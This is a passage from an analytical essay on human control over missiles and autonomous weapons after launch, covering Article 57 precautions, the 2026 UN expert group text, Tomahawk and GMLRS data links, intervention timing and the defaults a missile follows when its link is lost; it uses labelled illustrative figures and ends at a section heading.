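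A missile with no link can only have limits set before launch. With the same figures, a commander who accepts a 1 percent risk could allow a flight of about ten minutes, in which a missile at Tomahawk speed covers 144 km. For a remote radar station, where such events might be a tenth as likely, the same commander could allow 100 minutes and 1,440 km. This difference is a reason to combine limits on time with limits on the type of target and its surroundings, as the ICRC does, instead of setting one maximum for all attacks.

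| Missile with no link | Can a person intervene? | What limits set in advance would have to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to coordinates | No | A short flight, or a target whose surroundings rarely change |
| Homes on a ship the crew chose | No | Also, that the seeker will probably find no other ship |
| Searches an area for any target of one type | No | Also, a small area, a short search, no civilians nearby and only targets that are military by nature |

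If intervention were always necessary, all the missiles in the table would be unacceptable, and so would Trident. The ICRC does not go that far. Its proposed rules cover only autonomous weapons, so they exclude a missile that flies to coordinates a person chose. This is a gap, because the people fleeing across the bridge are in the same danger whether or not the missile selected its own target.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

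The law on precautions applies to every weapon. Its main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who conduct military operations to take constant care to spare civilians. Before an attack, planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm.

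Article 57 also applies after the decision to attack. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This is the strongest legal support for the view that control must continue, because the duty would make no sense if responsibility ended with the order to fire.

What this duty requires is less clear once nobody can recall the missile. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that the duty binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On this reading, which is hard to avoid, a crew that learns of a ceasefire after firing a missile with no link breaks no rule by failing to stop it. The crew can still hold back missiles it hasn't fired, so if six of the ten missiles in an attack have left, the duty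 to suspend applies to the other four.

The duty to choose suitable weapons has more effect, because it applies before launch. If a commander has missiles with and without data links, and either type could destroy a target beside a busy market, choosing one without a link gives up a feasible precaution. The commander would need a good reason for that choice, such as heavy jamming in the area.

A faster missile can sometimes be a better precaution than a link. A ballistic missile covers 800 km in about eight minutes. At the made-up rate of 0.1 percent a minute, the chance of a relevant change during its flight is 0.8 percent. Nobody can stop the missile if that happens, but the risk is still lower than the almost 3 percent for the cruise missile whose operator notices half of the changes. A slow missile needs both a link and an attentive operator to keep the risk as low as 0.8 percent.

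Some supporters of continued control would argue that a state should not escape the duty to cancel an attack by buying weapons that nobody can call off after launch. They could raise this under Article 36 of the protocol, which requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. But throughout the protocol's history, states have used shells, bombs and unguided rockets without treating them as unlawful because they cannot be recalled. The argument is therefore stronger as a case for a new rule than as an interpretation of the existing one.

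Under Article 57, the duty to cancel an attack starts when it "becomes apparent" that the facts have changed, which means someone must learn of the change. The article does not expressly require attackers to keep a live picture of the target. Its requirement of constant care suggests that they may not simply stop looking, but it does not settle what resources they must devote to monitoring.

Some major military powers, including the United States, have not joined the protocol. But customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and the ICRC's study of it lists a similar duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC argued that the need for control should guide any treaty on autonomous weapons, even if the treaty does not list "human control" as a requirement. It noted that the UN's expert group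 had agreed in 2023 that control is needed to comply with the rules on precautions, among others.

### The military case for a link

A military may want a link even if it thinks the law does not require one. Suppose a commander attacks ten targets with two missiles each. The second missile arrives five minutes after the first, and each has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. Without links, the twenty missiles destroy 9.6 targets on average. With links, and a way to see which targets the first missiles destroyed, the commander can redirect about eight of the second missiles to other targets. The twenty missiles then destroy about 16 targets, provided that those other targets are within reach.

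A link also helps against ships and mobile launchers, which may have left by the time the missile arrives. The link can prevent strikes on friendly troops who have advanced faster than planned. Strikes on the wrong target can harm the attacker too, since they waste missiles and can turn allies and neutral countries against the war.

However, commanders who want a link because it makes missiles more effective may not want the missile to depend on it. They may prefer the missile to continue to the last target it received if the enemy jams the signal. Someone who wants the link so that people can stop the attack has more reason to want the missile to abort.

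### The Swedish drone test

In a 2026 test, a person drew the area where a Swedish drone could attack, and the drone chose its own target inside it. The test is an example of control through limits set in advance.

Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon used this way would be autonomous unless the operator had also selected the target or a specific group of targets. The ICRC would want to know where the boundary lay, what kinds of target the drone could choose, how long it could search and whether civilians might be present. The organizers can control who enters a test range, but in war someone has to find out who is in the area, and that information has to remain accurate until the drone strikes.

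Checking the target area before launch is less reliable for a long-range missile. A drone that takes off nearby can reach the area minutes after someone has checked it. A cruise missile fired from 800 km away arrives 56 minutes after launch. By then, a truck traveling at 60 km/h could have entered the area from 56 km away. A smaller target area would not keep the truck out, but operators could protect it if they were able to check the area again during the flight and call off the missile.

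### The UN expert group's text

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-party treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On September 4, 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on three years of work, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report contains "elements" for a future agreement but is not itself a treaty.

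Paragraph 25 of the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) quotes an earlier version by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. That version covered combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without a human operator intervening.

Whether a missile that homes on a ship by itself counts as autonomous depends on what people determine before the attack, according to subparagraph 25(a). If they set only a category of targets or the targets' characteristics, and the weapon selects which objects to attack, it still counts as autonomous. The subparagraph makes an exception where people have determined a specific target or "specific group of targets."

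In den Bosch explained the exception a few hours before the group adopted the report, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. He also said that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group adopting the report had rejected wording based on what a system's designers intended it to do.

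Ordinary homing missiles therefore fall outside the description when a crew fires them at a target it has chosen. The text does not name them, but delegates understood the effect. Germany's delegate mentioned concerns about "the exclusion of systems like fire-and-forget," and Spain's called the sentence an exclusion. The result for common cases is close to that of the US directive:

| Missile and use | UN expert group's description | US directive |
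|---|---|---|
| Flies to coordinates a person chose | Not covered | Semi-autonomous |
| Homes on a ship the crew chose | Not covered | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches for any warship of one class | Covered | Autonomous |
| Able to choose its own target, but the crew always chooses | Unclear | Semi-autonomous, if the military intends no other use |

The last case is unclear because the chair's two explanations support different answers. The missile can select targets, which suggests that the description covers it, but the crew has determined the specific target, which suggests that it doesn't. In den Bosch told delegates to read the subparagraph's sentences together and consistently, but that does not decide the case.

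Several states objected to the exception during the final week. Ireland called it a loophole because it did not account for how far and how long a weapon travels after the operator has assessed the target. Brazil proposed adding language on the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh wanted the exception to cover only a "group of specific targets," so that people would have to determine each target in the group. The chair kept "specific group of targets," and his explanation set no limit on how old the operator's decision could be. A missile that flies for an hour toward a ship the operator chose before launch is therefore treated the same as one that flies for a minute.

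Introducing the report at a preparatory meeting, In den Bosch said that it also requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Earlier drafts had used "context appropriate human judgment and control," according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Some campaigners saw the wording as a step back from their standard. The UN disarmament office's program for the September session lists an event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA, 2026).

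Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also stated for the record that weapons may perform autonomous functions within limits that a person authorized beforehand. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. Under either interpretation, a military could meet the requirement for human control entirely through decisions made before launch.

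Supporters of a treaty had mixed reactions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress of the talks, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

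### The Seventh Review Conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that this count includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

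*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

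The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that states will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss president of the conference called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The mandate as reported does not specify which weapons the instrument would cover, so it neither includes nor excludes homing missiles. The expert group's description remains the best guide, but it is provisional. According to Türkiye, paragraph 25 leaves room for later understandings. States that see the exception for specific targets as a loophole could try to narrow it in 2027.

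### Missiles already in use for decades

The most common objection to this view is that it would classify as uncontrolled some weapons that hardly anyone considers out of control. The Harpoon anti-ship missile, which the US Navy has had since 1977, flies toward its target, switches on its radar and homes on a ship without anyone watching. If control had to continue until impact, the Harpoon would count as uncontrolled.

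The ICRC answers that defining a weapon as autonomous does not make it unacceptable. Its definition is deliberately broad. The ICRC (2016) argued that including some existing weapons makes it possible to examine what makes them legally and ethically acceptable. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons."

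This approach gives a fairly reassuring result for a missile like the Harpoon. A warship is military by nature, the search is short, and in open sea there may be no civilian ship nearby. These conditions provide much of the protection that a data link to an operator would. They provide much less in a crowded strait, where the missile might home in on a ferry. Because the protection depends on where the missile is used, a navy's long experience with it in open water is poor evidence that it is safe in the strait.

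Armies laid anti-personnel landmines for generations, but this long use did not make them acceptable, and most states agreed to ban them in 1997. A landmine also attacks whatever sets it off, with nobody watching, but it can do so for decades after a war has ended. A missile that flies for an hour and then crashes is a much smaller danger, which supports the ICRC's emphasis on duration.

The ICRC also worries that the conditions that made older weapons tolerable are changing. In a paper on how the law applies to autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) warns of a trend toward looser limits on where militaries use them and against what. With a fire-and-forget weapon, the crew finds the target before firing. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a phrase for the new kind of weapon, "fire, forget and find," from the UN report on the Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

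These answers keep most existing missiles acceptable, but they weaken the claim that control must continue during the attack. If tight limits before launch can make up for the lack of a link, control over a Harpoon in open water comes from decisions made before firing, which is close to the US directive's approach. Supporters can reply that limits are second best, acceptable only to the extent that they keep the situation from changing before impact. That reply commits them to treating a longer flight as a reason for a link even when a person chose the target, which the directive does not require. By that standard, the old missile that most needs a link may be a cruise missile that flies for an hour to a fixed address in a city.

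## What a data link lets a person do during flight

The Tomahawk Block IV can fly for an hour to a fixed target in a city, and it has a two-way satellite link. Navy officers and officials have publicly described what the link carries and how well it has worked, so the missile is a good case for judging how much control a link gives a person.

A data link lets a person control a missile until impact only if someone learns that the situation has changed and a new order reaches the missile while it can still turn.

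### The messages a Tomahawk controller can use

A satellite network connects each missile to controllers, who follow its progress and can send it new instructions. They do so when directed by the authority that ordered the strike, so the person at the console may not be the one who decides to redirect the missile. Lieutenant Byrnes, strike warfare officer on the destroyer USS Stethem, described these messages in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, soon after the missile entered service in 2004. Byrnes was enthusiastic about the control system, which the Navy had tested on the Stethem.

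A controller can request a missile's health and status. The reply gives its estimated distance and time to the target, the results of its built-in tests and an estimate of how likely it is to destroy the target. This helps the controller choose which of several missiles to redirect and shows how much time is left to act. The reply covers only the missile, so the controller needs another source for information about the target, such as whether a building is empty or full of people.

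One possible source of information is the missile's own camera, which can take digital pictures along the route and send them back. Byrnes mostly had bomb damage in mind. One missile strikes, a second photographs the result as it flies over, and the commander decides whether to hit the target again. A picture could also show that a target is not what the planners thought, if the missile passes over it and someone studies the picture in time. That person would have to work quickly, because a missile at Tomahawk speed travels 14 km in a minute.

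The other messages change what the missile does. The simplest is the "flex," which switches it to an alternative that planners loaded before launch. NAVAIR says there are 15 alternative targets. Byrnes also describes using a flex to steer around a newly discovered air-defense battery and continue to the original target. Planners can check every alternative as carefully as the main target before launch, so a flex takes little thought in flight. However, the controller can choose only among options that planners foresaw, and the checks on those options are as old as those on the main target.

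In a full retarget, the missile receives a new target and a new route while it is in the air. The target can be any set of GPS coordinates within reach. This gives operators the most freedom but also takes the most work, since they have to choose the target and plan a safe route to it during the flight.

An aimpoint update is quicker. It contains only a new target location, and the missile turns at once and flies straight there. Byrnes recommends it for targets that may soon move. If the planned route to a new target is 140 km and the direct line is 100 km, the missile arrives almost three minutes sooner by flying direct.

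The straight line to the new location ignores enemy defenses, the height of the ground and the rules that keep aircraft and missiles apart in the same airspace. The missile could fly into a hillside or through an area that friendly helicopters are using. The update also does not confirm what is at the new location. A Block IV steers to the coordinates it receives, even if they are wrong, and an error of a hundredth of a degree of latitude moves the impact point by 1.1 km. Only the people who send the message can check the new target, and they are likely to choose this message when they have little time for checking.

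Byrnes's list, which may not be complete, includes no message that ends an attack. Earlier Tomahawks could abort on their own if their chance of destroying the target fell too low, but this prevented wasted strikes rather than protecting bystanders. To stop a Block IV with the listed messages, a controller would have to send it somewhere harmless. This would be easier if planners had made one of the 15 alternative targets an empty stretch of sea or desert. Otherwise, someone would have to find a safe place to crash the missile during its flight.

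People can also delay the attack, because a Block IV can circle until it receives orders. Fuel limits how long it can circle. GlobalSpec gives its range as 1,600 km, so a missile that has flown 800 km has enough fuel left to circle for about 56 minutes if it burns fuel at the same rate. A controller who learns that ceasefire talks are close to agreement could use that time to wait for the outcome, as long as the target is not near the limit of the missile's range.

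### When the link worked half the time

In early development tests, the Tomahawk's link worked only about half the time. The aviation magazine Flight International reported that Keith Sanders, a senior Navy weapons official, called this "insufficient" at a symposium.

Sanders named two causes. The missile's radio modem had a bandwidth of 5 kHz and only three channels, so it could not handle much data. The military also rationed time on its satellites. A controller who had nothing to do with the missile assigned each transmission a slot and enforced a time limit on it. Sanders said that sending messages to the missile was so complex that the military would have to make adjustments before it could manage dozens of linked weapons at once. At the time, the Air Force was planning to put data links on all its future long-range weapons.

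A controller whose message fails can try again. If each try independently has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − 0.5^*n*. That is 75 percent for two tries and about 97 percent for five.

Repeated attempts to send a message are probably not independent. If the first failed because the satellite had no free slot, a second attempt a minute later will probably fail for the same reason. Suppose that something blocks the link for the whole flight on a quarter of flights, and that each attempt works two times in three on the rest. A single attempt succeeds half the time (0.75 × 0.67), but retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent, because no number of attempts can raise the success rate above 75%.

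| Number of tries | Failures independent | Link blocked on a quarter of flights | Every failure lasts the whole flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 72% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 75% | 50% |

The three columns start from the same test result, so a success rate of one half is not enough to determine how useful a second try would be. Both of the causes Sanders gives tend to persist. Every missile had the same modem, and a crowded satellite affects everyone who depends on it. A shared cause matters even more to a commander who wants to stop a whole salvo. Two tries for each of twenty missiles would reach about fifteen of them if the failures were independent, but either all twenty or none if the failures had a single common cause.

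A failed exchange also leaves the controller unsure of what the missile is doing. If no confirmation arrives, either the order or the reply may have been lost. Suppose each direction of the link works independently 71 percent of the time, so the full exchange works about half the time. Then about 41 percent of the missiles whose confirmation never arrived would still have received the new order and turned. A controller who assumed they were on their old course could warn the wrong people or send a second missile at a target that the first was about to hit.

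### The tests of 2015

In 2015 the Navy demonstrated the link in more demanding conditions. In January, the destroyer USS Kidd fired a Block IV that flew a preplanned route while a surveillance aircraft tracked a moving target ship. The aircraft sent the target's position to a command center at China Lake, California, which sent updates to the missile, and the missile hit the ship. In a second test, the Kidd fired at a target that Marines on San Nicolas Island had chosen, and the missile dived vertically onto it. Peck reported both tests from a news release by Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer.

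The Block IV is a land-attack missile with no seeker for finding ships, so the first test depended on the link. A ship moving at 15 meters per second covers 450 meters in half a minute, about three times the length of a destroyer. The missile could therefore hit a moving ship only if it had a very recent position or the ship held a steady course. Raytheon's account omits the ship's speed, the time of the last update, and whether a person looked at each update before the command center passed it on. Nobody would need to check the updates if the missile were only following a ship that someone had already chosen. As with the Patriot system, heavy data traffic does not prove that a person is making decisions over the link.

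A test later that year more clearly involved a human decision. The destroyer USS Gridley launched a Block IV off California. The missile took a picture, sent it to fleet headquarters by satellite and then circled until instructions arrived. Controllers at the US Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain sent it a new aimpoint on a Navy range off the California coast, which it hit. Tomkins (2015), in *Tomahawk demos new cruise missile capabilities*, reported that Raytheon wanted to show that several headquarters could control and redirect many missiles at once.

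Only one of those missiles was real. The rest were simulated by computer to save money. The test is therefore good evidence that a distant headquarters can look at a picture, hold a missile and give it a new target. It is weaker evidence that the Navy had solved the problem Sanders described, because simulated missiles have no modems and do not compete for satellite time as a real salvo would. Both 2015 tests took place on American ranges, and neither account mentions jamming.

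### The Block V upgrade

The Navy is converting its Block IV missiles into a newer version, Block V. In January 2026 it placed a $380.8 million order with Raytheon to overhaul two lots of about 90 missiles each, or roughly $2.1 million per missile, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks RTX Raytheon to upgrade navigation, communications, and jam hardening* (2026). The overhaul will add new data-link radios and longer-range satellite communications, make the missiles harder to jam, and extend their service life by 15 years. Raytheon should finish the work by April 2029.

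New radios address at least part of Sanders's complaint, since the old modem was one of the two causes, but they do not add satellite time. NAVAIR says the upgrade "maintains" the ability to send target updates in flight, which suggests that operators will have the same options as before over a more dependable link. Neither source gives a success rate for the new link, so the early figure of one half remains the only published number here. That figure is too old to use as an estimate for today's missiles and is more useful as evidence of how a link can fail.

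### Redirecting a guided rocket

Guided rockets are harder for a person to control after launch because they fly for only two or three minutes. The main American one is GMLRS, which the HIMARS truck launcher fires. It has a range of just over 70 km and steers by inertial navigation and GPS to coordinates that the crew enters before launch. If the target drives away before impact, the rocket still hits those coordinates.

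Lockheed Martin, the weapon's manufacturer, has spent at least three years working on a data link for it. The company began with RIG-360, a transmitter it was developing to communicate with air-defense interceptors in any direction. In 2023 it flew an aircraft carrying a trial data link along a path that imitated a rocket's and used RIG-360 to send target updates to the link. This was a "captive carry" test, meaning that the equipment stayed on the aircraft. Such a test can show that the radios communicate along roughly the right path, but not that they work at a rocket's speed and acceleration or that a rocket can act on the updates. Lockheed Martin (2023) called the trial a proof of concept and planned a flight test for 2024.

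On May 5, 2025, during the Balikatan military exercise in the Philippines, Lockheed Martin and the US Army shared targeting data among several systems and redirected a simulated rocket toward a moving surface target. Lockheed Martin (2025) described the demonstration as virtual, so no physical rocket had to turn. It tested whether systems not designed to work together could pass the data along quickly enough, which is a large part of the problem when a flight lasts two minutes.

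The first test to redirect a real GMLRS in flight took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and Lockheed announced it on October 28, 2026. A HIMARS launched the rocket, which received new target data from RIG-360 and a data link called Strigo and then destroyed a moving target. *HIMARS* (Σταύρου, 2026) reproduces Lockheed's posts on X, which also list the F-35 fighter among the connected systems. The F-35 was presumably the sensor that tracked the target. Lockheed had announced Strigo that August (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The company paid for the integration itself and hopes to sell the system to the Army.

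The announcement omits most of the details needed to judge the result. Łysoń (2026), in *Pocisk leciał, a oni zmienili mu cel. HIMARS właśnie dostał potężną sztuczkę*, notes that Lockheed did not disclose the target's speed, when the correction arrived, or how many updates it sent. InternetUA's *Боєприпаси HIMARS стануть керованими* (2026) adds that the company gave no details about the link's range or resistance to jamming. The description would fit a rocket that moved its impact point by 50 meters to follow a slow truck or one that moved it by 2 km.

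It is also unclear whether anyone chose a new target during the test. According to some headlines, the rocket changed targets. Lockheed wrote in its posts that it and the Army "redirected" the rocket, and that the rocket received updated targeting data. Either phrase could mean a different target or newer coordinates for the same one. A new target requires a new human decision, but newer coordinates for the same vehicle can go from the sensor to the rocket without one. In that case, the link helps the rocket hit the vehicle already chosen, even if the vehicle has driven into a schoolyard, but gives no one more control over whether the attack should continue.

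Most GMLRS rockets have no data link. Lockheed has not announced whether it would fit one to existing rockets or only to new ones, and InternetUA notes that American allies own older versions that would need modification. The company also suggests using the link on two longer-range weapons. The extended-range GMLRS flies up to 150 km, and Lockheed Martin (2025) describes it as compatible with existing launchers. The Precision Strike Missile (PrSM) is a ballistic missile with a range of more than 400 km.

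Lockheed is also developing the main alternative to a link for PrSM, a new seeker that is supposed to lock on to moving targets. Lockheed Martin's *PrSM Increment 2 Takes Flight and Advances Army’s Moving-Target and Maritime Capability* (2026) reports that a version with this seeker made its first test flight in March, covering 350 km. Either approach lets an army hit something that has moved since launch, and in its account of the Philippines demonstration Lockheed promoted the link as a way to do so without paying for an expensive seeker. With a link, people can keep every decision about the target if they want to and have the time, but they need sensors and radios that work throughout the flight. A rocket with a seeker needs less outside help, but people can't reconsider after launch unless it also has a link.

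### How much time is left to intervene

A link is useful only if there is enough time to use it. The time to spare is

**time left = time to impact − (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to maneuver)**

where the clock starts when the facts change. If the result is negative, the missile hits before anyone can affect it, however good the link is.

A rocket needs time to maneuver after it receives a correction. Suppose, for illustration, that its fins can push it sideways with a steady acceleration of 10 meters per second squared, roughly that of gravity. The distance it can shift is half the acceleration times the square of the time remaining. It can therefore move its impact point by 2 km with 20 seconds left, 500 meters with 10 seconds left, and only 125 meters with 5 seconds left. Łysoń also notes that later and larger corrections are harder for the rocket to make.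 A truck that drives off at 48 km/h when the rocket is launched is 2 km away after two and a half minutes, so under these assumptions an order to follow it must arrive at least 20 seconds before impact.

The table below compares a quick response with a careful one. In the quick response, a trained crew already watching the target takes 30 seconds to notice a change, 30 to decide and 10 to transmit, and the missile takes 20 to maneuver, for a total of 90 seconds. In the careful response, the controllers learn of the change after 2 minutes, a commander takes 5 minutes to check it and decide, transmission takes 1 minute because of a queue for the satellite, and the missile again takes 20 seconds, for a total of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The delays are made up, and the flight times of the rockets and the ballistic missile are rough. The table assumes that the facts change at launch, which leaves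 the most time to respond.

| Missile and distance | Flight time | Time left after a quick response | Time left after a careful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMLRS, 70 km | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute | None, almost 6 minutes too late |
| Extended-range GMLRS, 150 km | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes | None, over 4 minutes too late |
| PrSM, 400 km | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes | None, over 2 minutes too late |
| Tomahawk, 800 km | 56 minutes | 54 minutes | 47 minutes |

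If facts are equally likely to change at any moment of the flight, the share of changes that people can still act on is 1 minus the ratio of the total delay to the flight time. For the Tomahawk, this share is 97 percent with the quick response and 85 percent with the careful one. For the 70 km rocket, it is 40 percent with the quick response and zero with the careful one.

A link on a guided rocket therefore gives people very little opportunity to reconsider. An army could raise the share of the flight in which updates are useful from 40 to 80 percent by removing the human steps and letting the sensor update the rocket directly, which would cut the total delay to 30 seconds. The rocket would be much better at hitting moving vehicles, but people would no longer make any decisions after launch.

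Tomahawk controllers usually have enough time to respond, so other weaknesses matter more. At the earlier made-up rate of 0.1 percent a minute, the chance of an event that would make the commander call off the attack is 5.4 percent over 56 minutes. Suppose the careful response is fast enough for 85 percent of such events, the controllers notice only half of them, and the order gets through 75 percent of the time. The controllers then stop 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 32 percent, of the attacks they would want to stop, and the risk of an unwanted attack falls from 5.4 percent to 3.7 percent. A perfect link would lower it to 3.1 percent, while noticing every event with the link still at 75 percent would lower it to about 2 percent. On these figures, the Navy would gain more control by keeping a sensor on the target than by improving the radio.

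This result partly supports both views. A data link can reduce the risk that builds up over a long flight, as people who want continuing control argue. But it removes less of that risk than the phrase "can be redirected in flight" suggests, and most of the remaining risk depends on how well the commander chose the target and when to fire.

### Firing before anyone has settled on a target

Besides correcting a decision made before launch, the link can let a military postpone that decision until the missile is in flight. NAVAIR describes the Block IV as able to circle over an area to respond to "emerging targets," meaning ones nobody had identified at launch. A missile fired from a ship 800 km away takes 56 minutes to arrive, while one already circling 100 km from the target takes seven. If the target is a mobile launcher that fires and drives off within 15 minutes, only the circling missile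 could arrive in time.

How much choice people have during flight depends on what they decided before launch. In one of Byrnes's examples, a missile headed for a secondary target circles until a picture shows whether an earlier missile destroyed the main target. If the main target survived, the circling missile goes there instead. Planners have already studied both targets and chosen them with care, so the link adds one more decision, based on newer information. Byrnes also wanted strike group commanders to have authority to redirect missiles "under pre-determined conditions," which would set at least the limits of their choice before launch.

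The US Army tested a looser arrangement in August 2019 with a short-range glide bomb. An operator in a helicopter used an iPad to control a Gray Eagle drone and fired the bomb at one target. As it approached, a network of ground sensors detected another target that the Army considered more important. A second operator, in a command post, took control of the bomb and steered it to the new target (Sheftick, 2019, *Smart sensor network helps redirect missile*). This operator chose the target from a sensor report that was moments old, and in a real attack would have had almost no time to ask whether the sensors were right or who else was nearby.

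US policy makes little distinction between an operator who selects a target seven minutes before impact and a planner who spends a week choosing one. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous in both cases. This should concern people who think control lies in a careful choice before launch, because the data link can take away the time needed to choose carefully. It should also concern people who want control to continue during the attack, because extensive human involvement after launch may make the decision worse.

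Limited fuel also gives controllers a reason to accept a doubtful target when they have no good one. A Block V Tomahawk costs about $3.64 million, according to NAVAIR, and a circling one will crash within an hour or two if no one finds it a target. A commander can reduce the temptation by launching only when there is an approved target to fall back on. This also helps if the link fails, because a missile on its way to an approved target can still hit what a person chose. If nobody has chosen a target by then, what the missile does depends on the instructions its planners stored for a lost link.

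## What a missile does when the link is lost

A Tomahawk can circle only until its fuel runs out, so planners decide before launch what it will do if it loses contact while circling. This stored instruction is the missile's default. Human control ends when the link fails, unless instructions given in advance also count as control. If they do, control may survive, but only under some defaults.

A missile can lose contact because an enemy jams the signal, terrain blocks it, a satellite has no free slot, or equipment fails. The missile may be unable to detect the loss. If controllers send a message only when they want a change, silence could mean that they want no change or that their order to stop has not arrived. To detect a lost link, the missile has to expect a signal at set times.

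A regular signal also lets designers build a missile that breaks off its attack unless someone tells it to continue. This is safer for people near the target, but ordinary radio trouble can then end a justified attack. Suppose a signal is due every two minutes and each has a two-in-three chance of arriving. If one missed signal ends the attack, a third of the missiles will turn away when the first signal is due. If it takes three missed signals in a row, only about 4 percent will turn away after the first three, but a missile that has lost contact will fly on for about six minutes, or 86 km, before it reacts.

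### Five possible defaults

The simplest default is for the missile to continue to the last target a person approved. A person has still chosen the target, as with a missile that has no link, so people who think human control means choosing the target see no loss of control when contact fails. The danger is that the approval may be out of date and nobody can correct it.

Planners also have to decide which target counts as the last approved one. A commander might redirect a missile from a factory to a bridge because workers have returned to the factory. If the link fails before the whole message arrives, a missile that reverts to its original instructions will still attack the factory.

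A missile that continues toward a moving target after losing the link gradually has to search for it. The ship in the earlier example could be anywhere in 64 square kilometers five minutes after the last update, and in about 1,000 square kilometers after 20 minutes. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 1,000 square kilometers, the chance that the target is the only ship in the area falls from 94 percent to 36 percent. The missile's instructions are the same in both cases, but after 20 minutes it will probably have to select from more than one ship.

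A cruise missile, unlike a guided rocket or ballistic missile, can also wait by circling until contact returns. This follows a human decision not to attack without fresh approval. It works well for short interruptions, but while the missile circles, the target may leave and air defenses have longer to shoot the missile down. The missile also needs a second default for when its fuel runs low. If that default is to continue to the target, a missile that has circled for 40 minutes will strike on information 40 minutes older than if it had flown straight there.

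The missile can also divert to a safe point, such as an empty stretch of sea, and crash there. People have then decided in advance both that it may not attack without contact and where it should come down. Planners have to reserve fuel for the diversion, and a 150 km reserve cuts a range of 1,600 km to 1,450 km. Fishing boats may have entered the chosen area by the time the missile arrives. The missile may also miss the safe point if the enemy is disrupting satellite navigation as well as the link.

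Ending the attack at once, for example by diving into the ground, needs no spare fuel. People have again decided that the missile won't attack without contact, but nobody has chosen exactly where it comes down. On an 800 km route that could be a desert or a suburb, so planners who use this default have to consider everything along the way.

The missile could also search for a target and choose which object to hit, within an area, time limit and set of target types that people have chosen. This is useful against moving targets, but it gives people the least control of the five defaults. The missile could hit a ferry that resembles a warship, or a warship that the commander had decided to spare. Under US policy, a missile intended to work this way is autonomous, even if an operator approves every target while the link works.

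### Why the default may matter more than the link

Suppose a military fires 1,000 cruise missiles on 56-minute flights, and contact fails for the whole flight on 250 of them. The table below compares two defaults for those 250, with some variations. For targets in busy surroundings, it uses the earlier made-up rate of a 0.1 percent chance each minute of something that would make the commander call off the attack. For remote targets, it uses a tenth of that rate.

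| Flights without contact | Surroundings of the target | Unwanted attacks if the missiles continue | Justified attacks lost if the missiles give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Busy | 14 | 236 |
| 250 | Remote | 1 | 249 |
| 100 | Busy | 5 | 95 |
| 1,000 | Busy | 54 | 946 |

In the first row, ending the attack by default stops about 17 justified attacks for each unwanted one it prevents. At $3.64 million per missile, that is about $63 million in missiles. A commander might accept this loss for a target in a city, but probably not for a remote radar station, where the ratio is almost 180 to one. It therefore makes sense to set the default separately for each target.

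The third row shows that a more dependable link reduces unwanted attacks if the missiles continue after losing it, and greatly reduces the drawbacks of a cautious default. A military that improves its radios can therefore more easily adopt stricter rules for what missiles do when the link fails.

The last row shows what an enemy could achieve by jamming every missile. If the missiles end their attacks when they lose contact, jamming works as well as an air-defense system, which gives the enemy a strong reason to use it. If they continue to their targets, jamming only stops the operators from redirecting them or calling them off. If they search for targets on their own, jamming may make them more dangerous to everyone nearby. Militaries therefore have a reason to keep secret what their missiles do when they lose contact, which also prevents outsiders from checking it.

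A link is likely to be least dependable near the most important targets, because enemies try hardest to protect them. A single cause can also cut off a whole salvo, leaving every missile in it to follow the same stored instruction. This supports the view that people exercise control mainly before launch. But people who want control to continue until impact can demand that missiles abandon the attack by default if they lose contact on the way to a target near civilians.

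### The 2012 rule and its removal

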